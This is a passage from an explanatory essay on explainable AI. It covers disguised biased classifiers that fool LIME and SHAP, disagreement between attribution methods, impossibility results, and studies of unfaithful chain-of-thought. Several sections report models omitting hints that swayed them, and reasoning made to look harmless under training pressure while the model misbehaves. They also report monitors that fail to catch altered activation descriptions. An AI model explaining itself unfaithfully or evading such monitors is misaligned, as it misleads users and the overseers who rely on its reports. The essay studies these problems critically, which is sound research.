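SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. When the disguise used two harmless features instead of one, it worked in only 67% of cases for the defendants and 71% for the communities. The classifiers built to fool SHAP also made the same decisions as the openly biased ones in only 75% to 91% of real cases, while those built to fool LIME always did.

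The experiment shows that an explanation that reveals no problem is poor evidence when the company that built the model has something to hide. It does not show how often LIME and SHAP are wrong about undisguised models. An auditor with a list of real decisions could have caught these classifiers by counting how many men and women each one approved. She would need to know that the tools rely on artificial cases to understand why she should also check real ones. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a method meant to foil such attacks, but an auditor would still need to know which attacks it can resist.

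### Tools that disagree

A more common problem for honest analysts is that different tools explain the same prediction differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and towards granting it in another.

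Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets. The methods disagreed severely about a network that sorted news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the eleven most important words had the same rank in both explanations. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which large patches mattered, with a rank correlation of about 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement). But two gradient-based methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001, which is no better than chance.

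Two methods can disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things. Suppose a network subtracts one point for every £1,000 of debt, up to 40 points, and an applicant owes £60,000. The gradient for debt is zero, because owing a few pounds more or less wouldn't change the score. SHAP, with a debt-free applicant as its reference, gives debt −40. An analyst who knows what each method measures can choose the one that fits the applicant's question, or use both.

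Many practitioners seem to choose between explanations in other ways. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants picked SHAP 67% of the time it was an option, and gradient times input only 7%. They often chose a method because it had better theory or a more recent paper behind it, or because its explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because an analyst who rejects surprising explanations will also reject the ones that reveal a fault. Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

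The problem persists. In the survey reported in the 2026 *Position*, 44% of practitioners said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that explanation methods agree more often, but takes no position on whether the explanations are true. Analysts who treat agreement as a sign of truth could then become more confident without being right more often.

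### What an attribution cannot reveal

Some mistakes would remain even if everybody used the same tool and calculated its results perfectly. Suppose two networks score applicants by debt alone, and both give 80 points to someone with no debt and 40 to someone who owes £20,000. Network C subtracts two points for every £1,000 owed. In Network D, the score falls to 30 at £15,000, then rises by two points for every further £1,000. With the debt-free applicant as the reference, SHAP attributes −40 points to the other applicant's debt in both networks. If she pays off £1,000, her score rises to 42 in Network C but falls to 38 in Network D, and nobody could tell from the −40 which will happen.

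*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference data. It is linear if, when a model only adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would have by itself.

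The theorem concerns someone who uses only an attribution to decide between two claims about how a model behaves near a particular case, for example whether more debt would raise or lower the score. Sensitivity is her chance of recognising one behaviour when it is present, and specificity is her chance of recognising the other. Both chances are for the hardest model of each kind. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that

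sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin instead of using the attribution gives a 0.5 chance of being right in each case, and the two chances already add up to 1. Using the attribution is therefore not guaranteed to work better than tossing a coin.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the case and that some of the reference data lie outside the range she is asking about. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way near the case and then follow straight lines elsewhere, which is normally true of neural networks of a reasonable size. Under these assumptions, there is always a model with any given local behaviour and any given attribution, as with networks C and D.

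A bank can avoid the theorem's limits by restricting its models. If it trained its network so that more debt could never raise a score, Network D would be impossible. An analyst would then know from the restriction, not from the attribution, that paying off debt can't lower the applicant's score.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a theorem about the hardest models might not matter much for real ones. For each of eight datasets, they trained ten networks and examined 20 cases. They tested whether each method could show if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output depended noticeably on the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image test was harsh because it used single pixels, which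 rarely matter much.

They recommend changing the feature and rerunning the model instead, many times if necessary. But an analyst will see the need for this only if she knows that the attribution doesn't answer her question.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a limit on rankings of features. Two features may carry nearly the same information, such as an applicant's total debt and her monthly repayments, and equally accurate networks can rely mainly on either one. A ranking that is faithful to each network therefore has to change when the bank retrains, while a ranking that never changes must be wrong about some networks or leave the two features unranked. To explain a single refusal, the bank needs only a ranking that is right about the network it used. But if it retrains every month, similar applicants may get different reasons in March and April,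 and its staff should know that this doesn't necessarily mean either set of reasons is wrong.

### How data scientists read the tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied what data scientists know about the tools they use. They gave eleven data scientists a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Some used SHAP. Others had an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, with software to display the curves. All received a tutorial.

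Kaur and colleagues had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which produced a sharp spike in predicted income at that age. Only four of the eleven participants noticed that something was wrong. One of the others said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

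A survey of 197 data scientists gave similar results. The researchers showed nearly half of them charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and considered the model about as ready for use. For each type of chart, at most 6% of participants accurately described what the scores meant, and about half did not understand the scores at all. Participants read the interpretable model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, which supports Rudin's preference, but they often misread both.

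Participants who had at least a partly accurate idea of how the tool worked made more careful decisions. One participant with only two months' experience of machine learning worried about the spike, while another with four years' experience saw no warning signs in the rearranged charts. These comparisons are only suggestive, because Kaur and colleagues did not plan them in advance or randomly assign which participants would understand the tool.

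In a later experiment, *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 119 practitioners to work with or without explanation tools. Those who received fixed charts spent about a fifth as long on the task as those with no tool, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools did not solve the problem. The researchers think people stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough. A better understanding of the tools did not protect participants from this, but those who were less confident and more sceptical tended to be more accurate.

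### Understanding the tool instead of the model

These studies do not rule out explaining a model that nobody understands, since an analyst can still rerun it, and LIME or SHAP may suggest what to try. But somebody has to understand the method used to explain it and that method's limits. A nurse can take a patient's temperature without knowing how the body regulates heat, but she has to know that a hot drink can raise the reading.

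The software does not always make such limits obvious. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) points out that popular tools rank features for a whole model by averaging the sizes of their local attributions, although the local methods were not designed to describe the whole model. If a bank's network took 50 points off the score of one applicant in a hundred for a past bankruptcy and ignored bankruptcy in everyone else, bankruptcy's average attribution would be half a point. An auditor who saw bankruptcy near the bottom of the ranking might never look at the applicants who were refused loans because of it.

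Zhong similarly distinguishes running a tool from interpreting its output. The software extracts possible evidence, and an analyst must work out what it means before explaining anything to others. The clerk who misread the −17.5 for credit history had skipped this step. Even if he had known all the network's weights, he could not have learned from them what a SHAP value is.

So post-hoc tools count against the understanding requirement if it means that explainers must know the model's algorithm. They support the weaker rule that explainers need a way to catch their mistakes. A bank can follow that rule without having every loan officer study Shapley values. An analyst can decide which questions the tool may answer, check a sample of its results by rerunning the network, and write instructions for the officers. The 2024 experiment suggests that she should check the results even when the charts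 look reasonable and she knows the tool well.

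## Explanations that models give of themselves

Anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer and get a reply in plain language within seconds, without help from a developer or an analyst. If such replies were reliable, people could get explanations of a model from the model itself, even if nobody understood how it worked.

Suppose the bank replaces its network with a language model that reads each application and recommends approval or refusal. It recommends refusing one applicant and writes that her debts are too high. This explanation is plausible, meaning it would convince a sensible reader. It is faithful only if her debts led to the recommendation. Her file might also contain a note in which the branch manager predicts a refusal, and the model might have based its recommendation on the note while giving the applicant the same explanation.

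### Reasons written before and after an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. An explanation that comes after the answer therefore cannot have influenced that answer, and is at best a correct report of how the model produced it.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example of an incorrect report. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the standard method of carrying the 1. Researchers used circuit tracing and found two parallel routes instead. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for a total of about 92. The other route works out the last digit, because features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95, the number closest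 to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same two routes as before. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic in its own way.

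This reply would help a pupil who wants to check the sum, because carrying the 1 does give 95, but an engineer who wants to know why the model gets some sums wrong would waste time looking for the carrying step. MYCIN had the opposite fault. It reported its steps accurately but could not give the medical reasons for them.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer, called a chain of thought, can influence the answer, much as written notes help a person with a long calculation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that this moves more of the relevant computation into language, which people can read. But when an ordinary model reasons only because a user asked it to, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else it writes. Developers train newer "reasoning models" specifically to work through problems at length before answering.

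A model's written reasoning can accurately describe how it reached its answer, but it doesn't always. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the square root of 0.64, they found internal features for a step it had written down, the square root of 64. They also gave it a problem that involved five times the cosine of a large number, along with a user's suggestion that the answer was 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which leads to 4, but it had worked backwards from the suggestion to get 0.8. Both written explanations looked like ordinary calculations.

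### The hint test

Few people can trace a model's circuits, so most tests of faithfulness put something in the prompt that is likely to influence the answer, then check whether the model reports it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions along with solved examples, whose options they had reordered so that the right answer was always in the same position. The models often picked that position in the new question too. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

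Later researchers have mostly used more explicit hints:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The bank could run the same test by adding the manager's note to files that the model had approved without it.

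In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of candour. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2025) also found systematic underreporting across more than 9,000 test cases.

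Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on twelve openly available reasoning models, using 498 questions and similar hints. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge, and it classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The table gives results for eight of the models, and the other four had acknowledgment rates between 56% and 63% with Claude as the judge.

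| Model | Reasoning acknowledges hint, judged by Claude | Reasoning acknowledges hint, second method | Final answer contains a word from the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 9.2% |
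| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 29.8% |

These rates are much higher than those from 2025, but much of the difference may come from the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Yanda Chen and colleagues' study, 59% in Chua and Evans's, and 75% in Young's. Young used more explicit hints and perhaps a looser standard, and the company may have updated the model. The scores also depend heavily on the method of judging. In the first method, Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second accepted any phrase that matched a list and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of other models. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68% under the first method and 99% under the second.

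The kind of hint mattered too. With Claude as the judge, the models acknowledged 79% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 54% of those presented as a professor's opinion, and 36% of those presented as the model's own answer in an earlier conversation. If this pattern holds outside quizzes, the explanation given to the loan applicant may well omit the manager's prediction, because that prediction is more like a professor's opinion than a stolen answer key. A model's size made hardly any difference.

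On a rough keyword count, the twelve models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers. Young concludes that models systematically suppress what they have recognised. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the instructions asked the models to select one option, not to explain their choice. Still, users often read only the final answer, and they can miss an influence that is plain in the reasoning.

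All twelve models were available by early 2026, so the rates may not apply to models released since. The test also covers only influences that researchers thought to plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning in answers to naturally worded questions without planted hints too. Reasoning models produced it less often than ordinary models, but still produced some.

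### Whether written reasoning is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that people should not treat a chain of thought as an explanation of a model unless they have checked it by other means. They want the written steps to be logically sound, to make a difference to the answer and to include all the relevant causes. They found that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret a model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

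Part of their argument is that written steps sometimes make no difference to a model's answer. Suppose a model writes that 12 × 12 = 144 and concludes that the square root of 144 is 12. If researchers delete the multiplication and the model still answers 12, it did not need that step. Models can also write down a mistake and then continue as if they had written the correct step. For example, a model might write that the longest side of a right-angled triangle is 16 cm and then use the correct length, 13 cm, to calculate the perimeter. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different perimeter.

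Barez and colleagues think one reason for inaccurate explanations may be that a language model processes information along many routes at once, as Claude did with 36 + 59, but a text can present only one step after another. The text will therefore tend to leave out routes that mattered. Training has helped only partly. When developers penalise suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway.

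One reply is that explanations can be useful without being faithful. A model might diagnose a disease by matching the patient to similar cases in its training data, then justify the diagnosis with textbook medicine. A doctor could check the textbook reasons against the patient's symptoms and accept the diagnosis. This works if the doctor has the knowledge and time to check the whole argument, as the pupil can with the sum. The applicant is in a weaker position because she can confirm that she has heavy debts, but not that the bank would have approved her without them.

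Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. Any short text must leave things out, so a missing hint does not prove that the rest is false. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%, so the reasoning had influenced the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

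They also separated two ways a professor's opinion could affect an answer. To measure its direct effect, they added the opinion to the question but kept the reasoning the model had written without it. To measure its effect through the reasoning, they left the opinion out and inserted the reasoning the model had written after seeing it. For three small models on three sets of questions, the inserted reasoning made the answer the professor favored more likely, although the reasoning did not mention the professor.

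This is good evidence that such reasoning is not always made up after the decision, but it doesn't help the applicant much. If the manager's note led the model to focus on her debts in its written reasoning, and that focus led it to refuse her, then the reasoning did contribute to the refusal. She still wouldn't know about the note, which is what she would most want to challenge.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked each model the same question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of several attempts would mention the hint. If c of n attempts mention it, the chance for a random selection of k attempts is

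1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With the professor's opinion, one model reached about 90% for 16 attempts, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. They take the rise as a sign that single explanations are often merely incomplete. However, a model that mentioned the hint only one time in ten, at random, would also reach about 81% in 16 attempts, because 1 − 0.9¹⁶ is about 0.81. An applicant normally gets one explanation, so the rate for a single attempt matters more to her.

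The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that incomplete reasoning can still be informative, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful. Both want researchers to test whether the written steps affect the answer. A developer can use reasoning that passes this test to look for a fault, but an auditor cannot treat it as a complete list of the model's reasons.

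### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers have also tried to translate a model's internal activity into words instead of relying on what the model writes. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues covers several such methods, including LatentQA, which fine-tunes a language model to describe another model's activity. More recent work focuses on natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026.

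As *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains, this method starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns the activity h at one point in the model into a text z. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activity. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activity. A sparse autoencoder works in a similar way, but researchers have to work out what its features mean. Here the result is already in English, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that nobody has to label any data to get it.

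The text can still be false, because training rewards the two copies only for the accuracy of what the second one produces from it. Similarly, a witness describing faces to an artist might always say "moustache" when a suspect wore round glasses. If the artist learned to draw round glasses on hearing "moustache", the portraits would be accurate even though the descriptions were wrong.

Researchers can check a description by comparing it with the passage the model was reading. Tests on three Claude models found the descriptions informative, but *From Correlation to Cause* reports that they also contained false claims about the passage, and that further training did not make these claims rarer. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also increased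 the number of unsupported details. Chen's alternative trains the verbaliser on the whole range of activity that would fit a description, instead of a single best guess. This slowed the growth of unsupported details without making the descriptions less useful.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows how descriptions of a model's activity can be specific and still unreliable. A monitoring model compared true descriptions with false ones. When the false descriptions came from other conversations, it picked the true one in all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent versions of the true description with one, two or four claims changed, it picked the true one only 56% to 64% of the time (guessing would give 50%). A developer could therefore be confident that a description belonged to the right conversation without knowing which of its claims to believe.

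Researchers can also check descriptions using problems whose answers they already know. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions could reveal knowledge a model had not stated, show that a hint had misled it, or show that it was making something up. Performance on every test improved early in training, but longer training sometimes made it worse. They got better results by drawing on activity from several layers and positions and by reducing the number of false claims.

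Such methods give developers only part of the understanding they lack. A description may indicate what information is present at one point in a model, but not how the model turns it into an answer. The verbaliser is also a neural network that nobody fully understands, so developers have to check its output too. Consistent with these limits, Anthropic uses similar tools for monitoring but not as its main safeguard. A description is more useful as a clue that developers can test. If one mentioned the branch manager's note, a developer could delete the note, rerun the model and see whether it still recommended a refusal.

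### Language models as go-betweens

The explainer can also be a different system from the one that made the decision. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) allows for this in its definition of an explainable system, and gives the example of a smart-home app that explains a coffee machine. Similarly, a bank could keep its loan network and have a chatbot explain the network's decisions to applicants.

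Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, want generative AI to help people answer "Why does this make sense?" instead of "How did the algorithm decide?" A nurse who sees that a model added 0.15 for kidney function and subtracted 0.08 for blood pressure does not learn why a new dose is medically sensible. A language model could explain why in terms she uses at work. Where appropriate, Meske and colleagues would put plausibility in context ahead of full detail about the algorithm. However, a fluent model can also write a sensible-sounding case for the wrong dose, and they recognise that somebody must ensure the explanations are faithful and medically valid. Their principles are still proposals, based on theory and on fieldwork with only six nursing staff and six AI experts.

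A more modest approach is to have the language model explain the output of an existing tool. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested this with 128 people recruited online. Participants saw charts from seven situations, including a LIME chart about heart attacks and a SHAP chart about the risk of death. They rated each chart twice, once without and once with an accompanying text written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

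| Rating from 1 to 5 | Chart alone | Chart with text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the model works" | 3.61 | 3.96 | +0.35 |
| Trust in the model's prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 | +0.26 |

Ratings of understanding rose in all seven situations, and people who seldom used explanation tools gained most. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed every attention check, but their results were similar to those of the full group. An earlier group of 63, who read texts by an older model, also had similar results. However, 59% of the main group said they used explanation tools at least weekly, so most of them were not typical laypeople.

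The texts also included information that was not in the charts. Truss and colleagues gave the language model extra facts about each system and told it to mention relevant improvements in accuracy. The text about faulty circuit boards, for instance, ended by stating that such charts had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That information could increase readers' trust whether or not they understood the chart.

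A go-between adds another source of error, because its text may misrepresent the chart, which may itself misrepresent the model. The experiment measured only how well people felt they understood, and did not test them with questions such as whether a typical credit history would have got the loan applicant approved. A fluent text that repeated the clerk's mistake about the −17.5 might have raised both ratings just as much.

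## Whether explanations help their recipients

A stricter experiment than the one by Truss and colleagues gives people a task with right answers and measures whether explanations improve their performance. A loan officer, for example, should accept the network's good scores and overrule its bad ones. Officers who see scores and explanations may do better than officers who work alone only because of the scores, so a fair test needs a comparison group that sees the same scores without explanations.

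### A readable formula and an apartment with three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, report four experiments with 3,800 people in all. In one of them, 1,250 people estimated the sale prices of apartments in a New York neighbourhood. Four groups had help from a statistical model and a fifth had none. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its formula or only its predictions. The two-feature formula was

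price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For ordinary apartments, both models gave the same rounded predictions, so the groups given a model differed only in what they could see of the model.

People who saw the short formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict. The published statistics imply a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations between them and the other groups with a model. They also had slightly more confidence in the model than people with the eight-feature black box. But they followed its predictions no more closely, even though people would on average have done better by copying the predictions than by adjusting them.

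The last apartment tested whether people would correct an obvious mistake. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the formula valued it at $1,516,000. With one bathroom, the value would have been $816,000. Most buyers would doubt that two extra bathrooms add $700,000 to a one-bedroom apartment. But people who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people with a black box did. The difference was only about 0.2 standard deviations, and about 0.3 when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and lower prices.

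Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd layout. To test this, they recruited another 800 people and showed half of them a red warning about the unusual apartments. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again stayed closer to the bad predictions than those who did not, by about 0.35 standard deviations. With the warning, the difference mostly disappeared. It also did not appear in an experiment where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model.

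The researchers had designed the trap by reading the formula, where they could see that the model would overvalue bathrooms. So the formula helped them find a fault but hindered participants who were trying to price an apartment. The study also tested only laypeople using one simple model, and an estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms immediately.

### When the AI is wrong

Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations on three tasks, with about 100 people in each group. In two tasks, people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, with help from an AI system that classified 84% of them correctly. In the third, they answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, 65% of which the system got right. Everyone who had AI help saw the system's answer and how confident it was. Some groups also saw an explanation,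 such as a short written argument for an answer or words that LIME had highlighted in a review.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Seeing the AI's answers and confidence raised this to 89%, better than either the people or the AI alone. Adding highlights to explain the AI's answer gave 88%, no measurable improvement. Explanations showed no significant benefit in the other two tasks either. For the reviews, highlights chosen by a person did not significantly improve accuracy over LIME's, so faulty software is unlikely to be the whole reason the explanations showed no benefit.

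The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This would happen if explanations mainly made people agree with the AI more often. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people had learned to distrust the AI on this task because they found most of its mistakes obvious.

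Doctors might use explanations more critically than online workers do. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to also receive explanations that marked parts of the X-ray.

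| AI help | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which clinicians used biased models. The explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which should have revealed the bias. But accuracy still fell by 9.1 points among clinicians who saw the explanations, compared with 11.3 points among those who did not. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.7 points worse with explanations to 7.2 points better, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful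 benefit, but it gives hospitals no good reason to rely on such explanations to catch a biased model.

### Placebo explanations and satisfied users

Even an empty explanation can change what people do. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues, someone asked to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the person wanted to copy five pages and gave no reason, 60% of those asked agreed. When the person added "because I have to make copies", which added no information, 93% agreed, almost the same share as for a real reason. With twenty pages to copy, the empty reason no longer helped, but a real one did.

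Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested a similar idea on 30 people in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Their prototype recommended food and gave one group real explanations, one group empty ones and one group none. People reported similar trust after real and empty explanations. Groups of about ten are too small to show that the two have the same effect, but the design is useful because it separates the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of being given one. Truss and colleagues had no group with empty texts, so part of the extra trust they measured may have come from the mere presence of a text.

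Measuring satisfaction is therefore a weak substitute for measuring performance. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to produce and interpret explanations in a machine-learning program for non-programmers. At least 80% completed each task, and beginners in particular rated the explanations as useful and trustworthy. The researchers conclude that explanations improved people's confidence, but the study had no comparison group without explanations.

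Studies that measure both opinions and behaviour often find that people's views of explanations don't match the explanations' effects on what they do. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs. The AI's suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but explaining them by showing the importance of each feature did not increase that influence. The usefulness doctors reported did not correlate with whether the explanations had affected their prescriptions.

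Feeling well informed can even go with worse judgement. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who trusted the AI more agreed with it more often and were less likely to stick to their own correct answers when its advice was wrong. Better perceived understanding also partly accounted for participants' over-reliance on the system. These are correlations, so they don't establish that understanding caused the over-reliance. But they do mean that a bank's loan officers could say in a survey that they are delighted with their explanations and still approve the network's mistakes.

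### What the experiments show on average

The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined studies from 27 articles in which people sorted cases into categories. People did better with AI advice and explanations than with no help, based on data from 4,589 participants. In a separate comparison with 7,706 participants, adding explanations to AI advice produced a small gain over advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true average may be smaller still.

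Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations that show similar cases. This suggests that switching from SHAP to counterfactuals would not, on average, make explanations more helpful. But an average over many tasks can hide cases where one type of explanation suits a particular task. An applicant who wants to know what to change probably needs a counterfactual, and tasks that ask people to sort cases into categories don't test that.

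The largest recent synthesis is more encouraging about explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers about people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people without it by about half a standard deviation, and the advantage was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). However, this comparison is less direct because it is between different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better AI systems or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and say it does not establish a cause. They also tested many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests.

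In the experiments that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. If explanations reliably showed people when to overrule an AI system, we would expect people with AI to do better than that.

Medical studies follow a similar pattern. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the pixels that mattered. The increase from adding the prediction was statistically significant, but the further increase from adding the map was not. The review rated eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias.

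How much a positive result shows depends on which cases the researchers chose. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers tested only correct advice. In that design, anything that makes people follow advice more often also makes them more accurate, so an explanation with no useful content might have produced the same benefit.

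### Whether developers find planted faults

Developers use explanations mainly to look for faults, so researchers can test an explanation method by planting a fault and seeing who finds it. In an early example from their paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures chosen so that it would learn to rely on snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing explanations, ten of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After LIME had highlighted the snow, only three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

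The effect was large and in the right direction. But the experiment had no group that simply looked at the pictures a second time, and snow is easy to recognise once somebody has highlighted it. Adebayo and colleagues, who had tested saliency maps by randomising networks, set harder problems in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). Some attribution methods could reveal that a network relied on the background of a picture, but none could conclusively identify training examples with wrong labels. In a separate experiment, people acting as quality testers for models that recognised animals failed to identify the defective models from the attributions and relied mainly on whether the predictions were right.

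The snow experiment also left out the difficulty that developers normally do not know in advance what fault to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and other colleagues trained networks to depend on misleading signals and then tested three families of explanation, including attributions and methods based on concepts such as stripes. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not already know the signal, especially if it was something like a blurred background, which is hard to show on a coloured map. Attributions also sometimes suggested that a sound network depended on a misleading signal.

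These results fit those of Kaur and colleagues, whose data scientists found fewer than half of the faults planted in a dataset. Anthropic's teams, who knew that their model had a hidden fault, were more successful. Explanations seem to help developers most when they already have a suspicion to check. If the bank's engineers suspect that the network penalises short credit histories too heavily, they can look for that penalty and rerun the network to confirm it. Normal-looking attributions should not persuade them that the network has no faults.

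### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

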